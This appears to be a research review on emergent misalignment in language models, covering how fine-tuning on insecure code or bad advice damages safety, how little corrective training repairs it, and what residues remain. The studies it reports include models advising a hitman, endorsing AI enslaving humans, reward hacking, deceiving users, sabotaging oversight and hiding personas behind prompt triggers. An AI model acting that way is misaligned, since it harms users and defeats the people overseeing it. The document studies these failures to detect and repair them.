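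Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a small add-on has too little capacity to learn the insecure code as a separate skill, so the easiest way to fit the data is to strengthen a persona that would write such code. Ordinary fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill by itself. This explanation doesn't hold for every dataset. Fine-tuning all the weights on bad medical advice did produce broad misalignment, and steering the model away from the persona during training raised the rate from about 24 to about 50 percent. The persona direction is therefore only part of the mechanism, at least for openly harmful data. They describe their work as a case study of one model family, with some results from a single training run.

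For broad misalignment in Qwen2.5, the evidence favors amplification over erosion. Some erosion seems to accompany it, but erosion also occurs without it. The difference matters because elasticity is a return toward the pretrained model, and most of the characters that model can produce aren't malicious. A model that starts to act as one harmful character moves away from the assistant without necessarily getting closer to the pretrained model's usual mix. A loss of safety after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence for elasticity unless someone also measures the distance to the pretrained model, as Ji and colleagues did for their table.

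### Changing what the model returns to

If later training pulls models toward pretraining, developers could try to give the alignment data more weight. Ji and colleagues suggest making the amounts of training data for different goals as similar as possible, and using the theorem to calculate how much data each goal needs. With $k = 10{,}000$, equal amounts would require an alignment dataset as large as the whole pretraining corpus. The theorem's problems with sign and size would also affect the calculation.

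The alternative is to change the pretraining data so that a model that returns to its pretraining no longer returns to unsafe behavior. Ji and colleagues mention cleaning the training data, which they describe as effective but not especially cheap or feasible. Developers could also add text in which AI systems behave as their developers want. Suppose a model has 10 trillion tokens of pretraining text and 1 billion tokens of alignment data. Adding 100 billion tokens of such text would enlarge the corpus by 1 percent and lower the ratio of other text to aligned text from 10,000 to about 100.

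That ratio probably understates the effect, because a pretrained model's predictions depend on the text so far rather than on one average over its training data. Text about how an AI assistant responds to a user may be rare in an ordinary corpus, so the added 1 percent could make up most of the relevant training data when the model continues such a conversation. The pull toward pretraining would then lead to roughly the behavior that post-training aims for, and further fine-tuning would have less to undo.

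The same pull would preserve any faults in the added text. If the imaginary assistants in that text praise every manuscript, a developer who later trains the novelist's assistant to be candid would be working against both its pretraining and its post-training.

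## How little corrective training brings safe behavior back

In the rebound experiments, training on a few hundred unsafe examples undid the effect of thousands of safe ones. Repair seems to take just as little data. Researchers have used about a hundred good examples, and in some cases only one, to correct models that fine-tuning had damaged. Much of this work concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general.

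### From insecure code to murder advice

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give the original example in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. In one, a user asks for a function that copies a file, and the code also gives everyone on the computer permission to change the copy.

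The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time on new requests, as expected. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested a hitman to a user fed up with their husband, and wrote that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

Training on secure code or on the educational version of the insecure dataset didn't have this effect. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model picks up on the intent the examples imply, since only an assistant that means harm would put a security hole in someone's program without mentioning it.

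They also fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests. Those models complied but weren't broadly malicious, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused harmful requests. Fine-tuning can therefore damage a model in two fairly separate ways, and a repair that restores refusals may not fix emergent misalignment.

### About 120 correct examples

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then trained it further on correct examples, either secure code or sound health advice. They measured misalignment as the share of answers to 44 prompts that a grader model judged to show malicious intent toward people or to promote illegal or unethical acts.

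The score started above 10 percent. After 35 training steps with four examples each, it was 0.1 percent for the model trained on secure code and 0.5 percent for the model trained on health advice. The 0.1 percent came from a single ambiguous answer. Thirty-five steps of four make 140 examples, but the paper reports 120 in one place and 200 in another, and OpenAI's summary of the work, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), reports 30 steps and 120 examples. All of these counts are between 2 and 3.5 percent of the number of bad examples.

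The return was less complete on other measures. In a broader set of bad behaviors, all declined, but some hadn't returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model corrected with health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Health advice evidently stopped the bad behavior from spreading to other subjects but did less to reduce the insecure coding itself. Wang and colleagues limit their claim to this type of emergent misalignment and don't expect light fine-tuning to fix every misaligned behavior.

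Harmless data doesn't always help. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless text written by humans, it became slightly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps. In contrast, GPT-4o had written the correct examples that repaired the damaged model, so even the health advice carried some of the usual manner the researchers wanted to restore, along with the facts.

### Why a few examples could be enough

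The proposed explanation is that harmful fine-tuning does most of its damage by making one internal feature more active. Wang and colleagues looked for features that became more active after the fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of tool that supplied the steering directions in the restart experiments. The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and they call it the toxic persona. Adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from those of the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

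They explain this as amplification. A stronger malicious character makes insecure code more probable, so training on insecure code strengthens that character, and training on correct examples weakens it again. If the same character produces both the answers about hiring a hitman and those about enslaving humans, a correction doesn't need to cover each subject separately.

They also ran the harmful fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. This again favors amplification over erosion, because that model had no safety training to erode.

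The good character may weaken at the same time. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some features became less active in misaligned models. Increasing the activity of some of these features re-aligned the models without any training. Like the honesty steering described earlier, this works only while the steering is applied, but it shows that the misaligned models still contained features that could produce aligned answers.

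### One safe example

The smallest repair so far for lost refusals used a single example. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned several models on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They then trained each damaged model for ten passes on one exchange, in which a user asks how to bypass system security checks and the assistant declines and recommends following the security guidelines. The attack success rate is the percentage of harmful requests that a model fails to decline.

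| Model | Before fine-tuning | After 100 harmful examples | After one safe example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

The repair also worked after 500 or 1,000 harmful examples. In a separate experiment with GPT-4.1, 10 examples, the minimum OpenAI's service allowed, brought the rate from 12.4 percent to zero. That model was much less damaged before the repair, because its fine-tuning data were ordinary database queries.

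The training pushed all three models in the table somewhat past their original refusal rates, much as the inserted reminder in *ContextEcho* overshot the default manner. Their scores on database queries, arithmetic and summarizing changed by at most 0.3 points, so the models didn't start refusing everything. But those tasks contain few requests that a model might wrongly refuse.

Recovery also depends on which single example is used. Zhang and colleagues used a selection algorithm to pick theirs from 256 candidates. In Llama 2 7B, which complied with 95.2 percent of harmful requests after the damage, general refusals like the one about security checks lowered the rate to 0.3 percent or less. A refusal about malware left it at 16.4 percent, and one about tailored financial advice left it at 15.2 percent. Adding more safety examples improved safety very little and lowered scores on the ordinary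 task.

### The low-rank safety gradient

The reason one refusal can stand in for many is to be found in its gradient $g$, the change to the weights that would make that refusal less likely most quickly. Training moves the weights the opposite way. For each weight matrix, $g$ is a matrix of the same size, and singular value decomposition splits it into simple patterns in order of strength:

$$g = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

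Each $u_i v_i^\top$ is a pattern of change across the whole weight matrix, and $\sigma_i$ is its strength. The share of the gradient's energy in the $k$ strongest patterns is $\sum_{i \le k} \sigma_i^2 / \sum_i \sigma_i^2$. With strengths of 9, 3 and 1, for example, the first pattern accounts for 81/91, or 89 percent. In the four open models Zhang and colleagues examined, the 20 strongest patterns accounted for 86 to 95 percent, although the matrices can have thousands. The gradient's main directions were also nearly opposite to those of the harmful examples' gradients, so a training step on the refusal counteracts the harmful training.

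They then edited the weights directly by subtracting these patterns:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha \eta \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

Here $\theta$ is the damaged model's weight matrix, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\alpha$ is a strength set by the researchers. With $k = 20$, this projection step restored refusals to their level from before the harmful fine-tuning.

The low rank is partly automatic. A training example contributes one simple pattern per token to the gradient of a weight matrix, so an example of 40 tokens can't produce more than 40 patterns, whatever it teaches. Better evidence comes from comparing the gradient of one refusal with the average gradient of many. For three general refusals, the directions overlapped by 0.75 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1, so different refusals seem to push the weights in much the same way.

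Zhang and colleagues also offer a theorem about how fast the repair works. Training gets within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible loss in a number of steps proportional to

$$r \cdot \frac{\ell}{\mu} \cdot \log \frac{L_0 - L^*}{\varepsilon}$$

where $L_0$ is the starting loss, $L^*$ the lowest possible one, $\ell$ the sharpest curvature of the loss, and $\mu$ a measure of how steep the loss stays until training gets there. The effective rank $r$ is roughly the number of directions in which the loss curves sharply. The number of parameters doesn't appear, and they take this as the reason why the repair needed ten passes or fewer in 7-billion and 70-billion-parameter models alike. But the standard bound for gradient descent under the same assumptions doesn't contain the number of parameters either, and it lacks the factor $r$. The theorem therefore doesn't show that low rank makes the repair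 fast. It also concerns only the loss on the training example, so it can't explain why the model goes on to refuse other requests. The overlap between refusals explains that better.

### A patch for many degrees of damage

One-shot repair did much worse when Li, He and colleagues (2026) tested it in *TRACE*. They trained all the weights of two models for five passes over one of three harmful datasets, repaired them with a single example, and measured the share of safe answers to a separate set of harmful requests.

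| Harmful data | Llama 3.1 8B: unrepaired → one example | Qwen 3.5 9B: unrepaired → one example |
|---|---|---|
| 100 examples (ShadowAlignment) | 18% → 100% | 3% → 36% |
| 500 examples (PureBad) | 10% → 67% | 5% → 53% |
| 1,000 examples (SafeRLHF) | 11% → 13% | 2% → 2% |

These results conflict with the claim that one example is enough no matter how much harmful data came before. Li and colleagues propose a competing method, so they had a reason to show where one-shot repair fails, but a rate that stays at 2 percent is hard to attribute to small differences in setup. The three datasets differ in both content and size, so the results don't show which difference made the repair fail.

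Their own method trains the repair, a small LoRA add-on called the patch, before the damage happens. Training alternates between two steps. First, with the patch switched off, the researchers train the model on a batch of harmful examples and a batch from an ordinary task, which damages it a little more. Then they freeze the model, switch the patch on, and train only the patch to refuse harmful requests and still do the task. Over the rounds, they train the patch on an increasingly damaged model. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could add the same patch to every customer's model without inspecting each one first.

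In all twelve tests with harmful data, at least 94 percent of the patched models' answers were safe, compared with 1 to 20 percent without a defense. When the harmful training ran for up to 30 passes, the lowest share was 98.7 percent. Task accuracy stayed within 1.7 points. Li and colleagues haven't yet tested attackers who know about the patch and train against it.

### Damaging the same model twice

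Most repair experiments damage a model once and correct it once. A pull toward the trained assistant should also affect later training, for example by making the model harder to misalign a second time. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-14B in *An Emergent Mirage*. They used 6,000 questions about money with risky answers, and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each. They trained some models on risky, then safe, then risky advice, and others on safe, then risky, then safe. They fine-tuned a LoRA add-on of either rank 1, the minimum, or rank 32. At intervals, they asked eight harmless questions 50 times each, and a judge model scored the answers for alignment and coherence.

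The evidence for a pull looked strong at first but did not hold up. Misalignment rose sharply in the first risky phase and fell within the first 40 safe examples. It then stayed low through the second risky phase, even though the same kind of data had misaligned the model before. If this result had held up, one short correction would have protected the model from later damage of the same kind, which would be a real limit on drift.

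The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they shortened the safe answers to a similar length and repeated the cycle, this time the second round of risky advice misaligned the model again. Bad medical advice gave similar results. The apparent resistance had come largely from the difference in length.

Rao and colleagues write in their abstract that the rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for length. But in the body they report that realignment still set in quickly with lengths matched, and that the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Their evidence fits the second account better. If that account is right, a few safe examples still correct the model, but the correction doesn't make it more resistant to misalignment.

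It is unclear why length mattered so much, but it may have given the model an easy cue. If safe answers are long and risky ones short, a model can learn to be reckless only when it answers briefly, and it would then look safe on test questions that invite longer answers. The same concern applies to repairing an insecure-code model with health advice, since the two kinds of data differ in much more than whether they are correct. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), which ran several rounds of misalignment and realignment with a range of fine-tuning methods, also attributes the outcome of realignment largely to the dataset.

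Rao and colleagues found that the gradient norm, which measures how strongly the training data push the weights at each step, was smaller during the safe phase than during the risky ones. They suggest that the model may resist misalignment and so need larger updates to become misaligned. This is weak evidence for a pull toward the post-trained assistant. Gradients are small whenever a model already predicts the text well, and cautious advice in GPT-4o's style is probably close to what Qwen learned to write in its own post-training. Averaging over more tokens can also make the gradient of a longer answer smaller. Even if the difference is real, it shows only that safe text pushes the weights less, not that anything moves the model toward safety between training steps.

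### How common emergent misalignment is

Being able to repair a model with little training matters less if the damage is rare or easy to avoid. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned one version of each of 12 open models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and another on secure code. They tested the models on 240 unfinished sentences to complete, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. Fine-tuning on almost anything can lower alignment a little, so they counted a model as emergently misaligned only if the version trained on insecure code scored significantly worse than the one trained on secure code.

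Of the 12 models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B were misaligned in both of two training runs with different random seeds. On a ten-point alignment scale, DeepSeek's insecure version scored 3.1 and 4.4 points below the secure one, and Qwen's scored 1.0 and 1.2 points below. Three more models were misaligned in one run, and the other seven in neither. Misalignment tended to be more severe in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67. Betley and colleagues saw a similar trend, with almost no misaligned answers from weaker models, 20 percent from GPT-4o and about 50 percent from GPT-4.1.

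The count depends on how the researchers question the models. When Betley and colleagues had their insecure-code models answer in the form of Python code, all of them gave misaligned answers more often, including some that had shown no misalignment on the plain questions. Some of the models that passed the sentence-completion test might fail a test that looked more like their training data.

Schreiber and Goldstein argue that emergent misalignment comes from training for too long. They saved copies of each model during its roughly 40 training steps and looked for the last copy without significant misalignment. For DeepSeek-V3.1 this was the copy from step 8, which had already learned 93 percent of the insecure-coding skill in one run and all of it in the other. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early avoided it and kept more than 90 percent of the skill. In the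 other two, the safe copy had 75 and 87 percent of the skill. OpenAI's service doesn't provide such copies of GPT-4o, so they lowered its learning rate to 3 percent of the default instead. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98 percent of the skill.

Betley and colleagues doubt that early stopping would work. In their Qwen2.5-Coder-32B experiment, the insecure model began to show more misalignment than the secure one after about 40 steps, while the coding skill kept improving well past that point. In both findings the skill comes first, but they differ on how much of it is still missing when misalignment begins. Copies also counted as "safe" if they showed no statistically significant difference from the secure version, so a little misalignment could have gone undetected.

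Early stopping failed when the training data were closer to the test. Training on reckless medical advice misaligned all 12 models, and stopping early never prevented this while keeping 90 percent of the skill. The training data may have taught some of that misalignment directly, because many of the test sentences concern safety and harm. This case is more relevant to the novelist's assistant. If a developer fine-tuned it on cheerful marketing copy, flattery would be close to the skill being taught, and stopping early might not keep the skill without the flattery.

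### What is still stored, and who has to notice

After harmful fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B went back to declining harmful requests of every kind in the test once it was trained on an exchange about bypassing security checks. That exchange contains no information about weapons, fraud or poisons, so the model must have kept its knowledge of which requests are harmful, and the harmful fine-tuning can only have changed whether it acted on that knowledge. Some of this knowledge probably comes from pretraining, so recovery after so little training doesn't show that the model kept everything post-training added. But it does show that the harmful fine-tuning left intact most of what the model needs to decline harmful requests.

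*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about refusals eroded by fine-tuning on harmless data. Ten safety examples reversed the effect of fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 reversed the effect of 5,000. Starting the model's answer with words such as "I'm sorry", with no change to the weights, lowered the attack success rate from 85.7 to 34.9 percent in one variant of Llama 3.1 8B and from 59.6 to 2.1 percent in another. The paper argues that a fixed opening adds no knowledge about safety, so the knowledge must still be in the model. This slightly overstates the case, because an apology makes a refusal the likely continuation even for a language model that never had safety training.

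In the recurrence used for conversations, all of these repairs are part of $\delta_t$, the correction from outside. They show that a small $\delta_t$ can have a large effect, but they give no evidence about $g$, the model's own tendency to return. A small amount of training can also undo safe behavior, since ten harmful examples were enough to break refusal in Llama 2. Corrective training limits drift only as reliably as someone detects the drift and applies the correction.

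Insecure-code models typically still refuse harmful requests, so a developer who tests only refusals would usually miss their misalignment. Rao and colleagues ran StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether models comply with harmful requests, on their misaligned models and saw no strong signal. Monitoring a model's internal features may reveal the problem before its answers do. When Wang and colleagues mixed 5 percent of bad examples into otherwise correct training data, the toxic persona feature became clearly more active while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared in the answers only when bad examples made up 25 percent of the health data or 75 percent of the code.

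A developer could skip detection and apply a correction after every update, as Li and colleagues propose with their patch. This works only for the kind of damage the patch was trained on, and correcting an undamaged model may do harm. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* found that realignment with three of its fine-tuning methods raised unsafety scores, and suggests that this can happen to models whose safeguards were already robust.

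The novelist's assistant would be a difficult case for any of these approaches because the problem might go unnoticed. Suppose a routine update has made it flatter people more. Training it on a hundred or so candid reviews would probably restore its frankness, but a refusal test doesn't measure flattery, and writers have little reason to complain about praise.

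## What remains after correction

A corrected model that answers well might have returned to its original state, or it might only answer well on the questions people usually ask it. Most repair experiments can't distinguish the two, because they check the repair with the same kind of question that revealed the damage. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) paired 12 kinds of misaligning data with 12 kinds of corrective data in Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. After most corrections, misalignment was low on broad questions in plain English, regardless of how the corrective data related to the misaligning data. This might mean that repair is easy, or that these questions are easy to answer well even when damage remains.

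### The same questions with a Python template

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, made the test harder by giving the questions a format that resembles the harmful training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary chats with a helpful, harmless assistant. They then asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, and collected 100 answers per question from each of three training runs. They asked the questions both plainly and with a standing instruction to fill in a template that stores the answer as a Python string.

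After 10,000 chat examples, the models gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. One model also matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. With the Python template, 0.41 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o.

The remaining misalignment is real but small, at about 10 answers in 2,400 with the template. For plain questions, the paper gives a rate of 0.1 percent in one place, zero in another, and about a tenth of 0.41 percent in a third. A single bad answer could account for both nonzero figures, since it would be about 0.1 percent of one model's 800 answers and 0.04 percent of the 2,400 from all three models. Ten bad answers with the template against one without it is unlikely to be chance, and the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, in DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 chat examples,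 and with a different set of chat data. But models whose training data were 90 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers 25 percent of the time with the same template, so the chat training seems to have removed about 98 percent of the effect.

The questions were also chosen to draw out bad answers, so the rate in everyday programming work is probably lower. But the bad answers that the template draws out aren't limited to bad code. The models again endorse extreme views and give harmful advice on subjects unrelated to programming. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning bad behavior that appears only when a prompt resembles the earlier bad training data.

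### Mixing good data with bad

The residue is much larger when the good and bad examples are in the same training set. Dubiński and colleagues also fine-tuned models once, on a mixture of insecure code and the same kind of chat data.

| Training of GPT-4o | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python template |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 0% | 0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 chat examples | near 0% | 0.41% |
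| Mixture with 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | below 0.4% | 25.0% |

GPT-4.1 was worse. Its rate was 31.2 percent at the 20 percent mixture and 43.3 percent at the 90 percent mixture, but stayed below 2.1 percent on the plain questions. A developer who asked only the plain questions would have seen little difference between a model trained on 20 percent insecure code and one trained on none.

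Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model can fit bad examples either by becoming worse in general or by becoming worse only when the prompt has certain features, such as a code template. Chat examples counteract the first change because they reward good behavior in conversation, but they do much less to counteract the second because few of them look like code. With the mixed data, the model also keeps training on insecure examples until the end, whereas in the two-stage experiment that training stops before the chat training begins. This probably explains much of the difference between 22.3 and 0.41 percent, though nobody has tested it directly.

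A topic can also be the cue. In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20 percent were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. When asked how to make a quick buck, it gave misaligned answers 4.3 percent of the time if the question specified the maritime industry, and never if it didn't.

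The novelist's assistant could acquire a flaw of this kind if its developer fine-tuned it on candid manuscript reviews and some gushing marketing copy. It might then criticize a chapter honestly but call the same chapter a masterpiece when the writer asked for help with the back cover.

### Safety training in chat, misalignment in agentic tasks

In the cases so far, the researchers chose the bad examples. Misalignment can also develop through reward hacking, in which a model learning to solve tasks gets a high score by exploiting the way its work is graded instead of doing the work. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. According to Dubiński and colleagues, models that learned to reward hack also became misaligned more broadly. The Anthropic researchers then gave them safety training based on human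 feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat.

That training brought misalignment to zero on tests that resembled chat, but up to 70 percent of the earlier misalignment remained on tests of agentic work. The 70 percent is the highest value among several tests, and it doesn't mean that the models misbehaved 70 percent of the time. It is still far more than the 2 percent or so that remained in the insecure-code experiment.

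Both experiments used chat data for the correction, so the use of chat data alone doesn't explain the gap. Reinforcement learning on many tasks may change a model more deeply than training on a few thousand examples does, or the agentic tests may have been closer to the original training than a Python template is to a request for code. The experiments differ in too many ways to decide between these explanations.

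Wang and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. They trained a model on real coding problems that it could cheat on. The model scored zero on their main test of misalignment, but it deceived users more and sabotaged oversight more, and the toxic persona feature was more active than before. In all these cases, the missed misalignment was in the kind of work where the model had learned it. A developer who corrects an agent with chat data should therefore test it on agentic work before concluding that the correction worked.

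### Traces in the activations

When Wang and colleagues trained their insecure-code model on sound health advice, the toxic persona feature became less active as misaligned answers became less common, but it didn't return to its level in the original model.

The leftover activity and the few misaligned answers that this model still gave both suggest that its return was incomplete, though it is unclear how much the activity matters. It could reflect a remaining tendency to behave badly, or it could be a side effect of fine-tuning that is too weak to influence the answers. Subtracting it and checking whether the last misaligned answers disappeared would help to decide.

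A feature can also be quiet in a model that is badly misaligned. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent emergent misalignment by keeping the responsible features from growing during the harmful training. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,900 examples of bad financial advice and selected 20 features from one layer that could both cause and suppress misaligned answers. They then trained with the loss

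$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k \in K^+} \max(0,\ z_k - z_k^{0})^2 + \sum_{k \in K^-} \max(0,\ z_k^{0} - z_k)^2\right]$$

where $z_k$ is the activity of feature $k$ in the model being trained and $z_k^0$ its activity in the original. $K^+$ contains the features that grow with misalignment and $K^-$ those that shrink. If a feature in $K^+$ had an activity of 0.5 in the original and rises to 0.8, the penalty is $0.09\lambda$. If it falls to 0.3, there is no penalty.

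After one pass through the data, 40 percent of the answers were misaligned without the penalty, 21 percent with $\lambda = 1{,}000$, and 2.8 percent with $\lambda = 100{,}000$, although 12 percent of the answers at that last setting were incoherent. The model still learned to give bad financial advice, as intended. But when training continued on the same data, misalignment came back even under strong penalties, reaching about 32 percent after two passes with $\lambda = 3{,}000$.

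The penalty stayed close to zero throughout, so the blocked features hadn't started growing again. In the same layer of the misaligned model, Ustaomeroglu and Qu found other features that could steer its behavior about 60 percent as strongly as the original set. Misalignment also returned when they froze all the later layers. It fell to zero when they replaced that layer's activations with the original model's while the misaligned model wrote each answer. The best explanation is that the model developed other ways to produce the same behavior, within that layer or before it.

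The bad advice was influencing the model the whole time, so this wasn't a corrected model relapsing by itself. But the result shows that a test of recovery can't rely on a fixed list of features. A developer who checked only the 20 features from the first round of damage would have found them normal in a model that gave misaligned answers a third of the time.

Rao and colleagues are more skeptical of internal measures in general. In their experiments, the model's representations swung back and forth throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, and they found little evidence for a stable internal sign of emergent misalignment. But the toxic persona feature separated every aligned model from every misaligned one among the GPT-4o versions that Wang and colleagues compared. The two studies used different methods and models, so the feature may be a good indicator in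 GPT-4o even if some other models lack an equally good one.

### Prompts that resemble the disturbance

A fully restored model would give the same probabilities as the original in every context and respond the same way to further training. Nobody can check every context, so testers have to choose contexts where a difference is likely. The experiments above suggest starting with the tasks in which the model learned to misbehave and with prompts that resemble the data that caused the damage.

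That works only if the developer knows what the damaging data were, and even then the right prompts can be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues show this with inoculation prompting, which aims to prevent misalignment by openly asking for the bad behavior in the training prompts, so that the model is less likely to become bad in general. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that it reduced misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic has started using it to train Claude.

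Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 in which the assistant answered personal questions as Hitler would, always in a distinctive format. When tested in that format, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of answers. They then repeated the training with inoculation, adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to every example. Most of the resulting models rarely or never claimed to be Hitler when tested without the instruction, but did so almost every time when it was included. The persona also returned at substantial rates under the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, which a tester would have had little reason to try.

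In the original work on emergent misalignment, training on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes seemed harmless, but that result also depends on the prompt. When Dubiński and colleagues said in the test questions that the answers were for a class, GPT-4.1 models with that training gave misaligned answers 7.1 percent of the time. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero, so the wording alone didn't cause the misalignment. For GPT-4o with the educational training, the rate was only 0.3 percent.

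Detecting small residues of misbehavior also takes many answers. If a model misbehaves in 0.41 percent of its answers, a test of 100 answers will miss the problem about two times in three, and a test of 800 will miss it about one time in 27. A tester who sees no bad answers in $n$ tries can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only rates above about $3/n$. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent therefore takes about 3,000 answers for each kind of prompt.

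The original model isn't always the right comparison, because Wang and colleagues found that some faults, such as hallucination, increased after any fine-tuning, whether the data was good or bad. A test of repair therefore also needs a control model fine-tuned on harmless data, like the secure-code models that Schreiber and Goldstein used.

### Misaligning the model a second time

A corrected model might pass all these tests and still be easier to damage than the original. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a theoretical reason to expect this. They derive how the probability $S$ of an aligned answer changes during fine-tuning. In the simplest case, with one-word answers and no spillover between similar words or prompts, the change in one training step is proportional to

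$$S(1-S)\left[(1-S)\,\lVert b\rVert^2 - S\,\lVert a\rVert^2 + (a - b)\cdot p\right]$$

Here $a$ is the model's distribution over words when its answer is aligned, $b$ is its distribution when the answer is misaligned, and $p$ is the distribution in the training data. $\lVert a\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared probabilities in $a$, which is large when the model nearly always gives the same answer. Huang and colleagues call the first two terms the rebound force and the last term the driving force.

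The rebound force describes how a model's current state affects its next training step. It doesn't act by itself, as the pull behind self-limiting drift would have to. If the training data match what the model already produces, the driving force cancels the rebound force exactly, and without training the model doesn't change.

The driving force explains why earlier training could matter even when its effect isn't visible in the answers. Suppose the novelist's assistant flatters in 1 percent of its answers, and 10 percent of those say "masterpiece". A developer fine-tunes it on copy that always says "masterpiece", notices the flattery, and corrects it until the rate is back to 1 percent. Now 60 percent of the flattering answers say "masterpiece". If the developer uses the same copy again, the driving force toward flattery is 0.6 instead of 0.1, although the rate of flattery was the same before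 each round of fine-tuning.

The factor $S(1-S)$ makes change slow when misaligned answers are very rare. If the forces stayed constant, a model that starts with 0.4 percent misaligned answers would need about a third less training to reach 20 percent than one that starts with 0.04 percent. Any increase in the rate would add to this difference. A residue that hardly matters in use could therefore matter for the next round of fine-tuning.

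In experiments on safety, emergent misalignment and sentiment, Huang and colleagues found that models with earlier alignment training became aligned again faster after later fine-tuning had weakened their alignment. Their formula treats aligned and misaligned answers alike, so it should also predict that a model becomes misaligned faster the second time. The formula assumes that the way training on one prompt affects answers to another stays roughly constant, which may not hold over long or repeated training.

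*The Art of (Mis)alignment* reports contrary evidence. Over several rounds of damage and repair, both became harder, and the models lost some general ability. The experiments trained models to comply with or refuse harmful requests, and emergent misalignment may behave differently. Rao and colleagues' repeated cycles don't settle the question, because a model that can be misaligned again might need more or less training to get there than it did the first time.

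The missing experiment would give the same harmful data to a corrected model, the original model, and a control that had gone through an equal amount of harmless fine-tuning, then record how many examples each needs to reach a given rate of misaligned answers. If the corrected model needed fewer than the control, the first round of damage would have had an effect that correction did not remove, even if every test before the second round had shown no misalignment.

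## When an agent keeps a memory, what a new session no longer clears

For an agent that keeps notes, a new session is no longer a complete reset, even when the weights stay fixed.

### From one session to the next

In most memory systems, a language model writes down what seems worth keeping from a session, and the software stores it in a file or database. When the user sends a message in a later session, the software retrieves the entries that seem relevant and loads them into the context. The model then answers as usual.

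Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Similarity*, describe the usual way to retrieve entries. A small model turns the user's message and each stored entry into vectors, $q$ and $v_m$, and the software ranks the entries by

$$S(q, v_m) = \frac{q \cdot v_m}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert v_m\rVert}$$

Each entry's score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the request's vector, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The software loads the few entries with the highest scores. Suppose a novelist asks for a verdict on chapter twelve, and the memory contains "found criticism of chapter three upsetting", which scores 0.7, and "is allergic to nuts", which scores 0.1. The software loads the first note into the context but not the second. The score measures only whether a note is on the same subject as the request, not whether it should influence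 the verdict.

The new session therefore clears the sixty messages of the old chat, but its context still includes a sentence that the assistant wrote under their influence. Deleting the note would complete the reset. Until then, the writer is using the assistant with a context that the developer probably never tested.

Many agents can also revise their notes. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, list four memory operations: add, update, delete and retrieve. They argue that errors in such a memory accumulate and persist, whereas a bad lookup in a fixed database spoils only one answer. Their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements.

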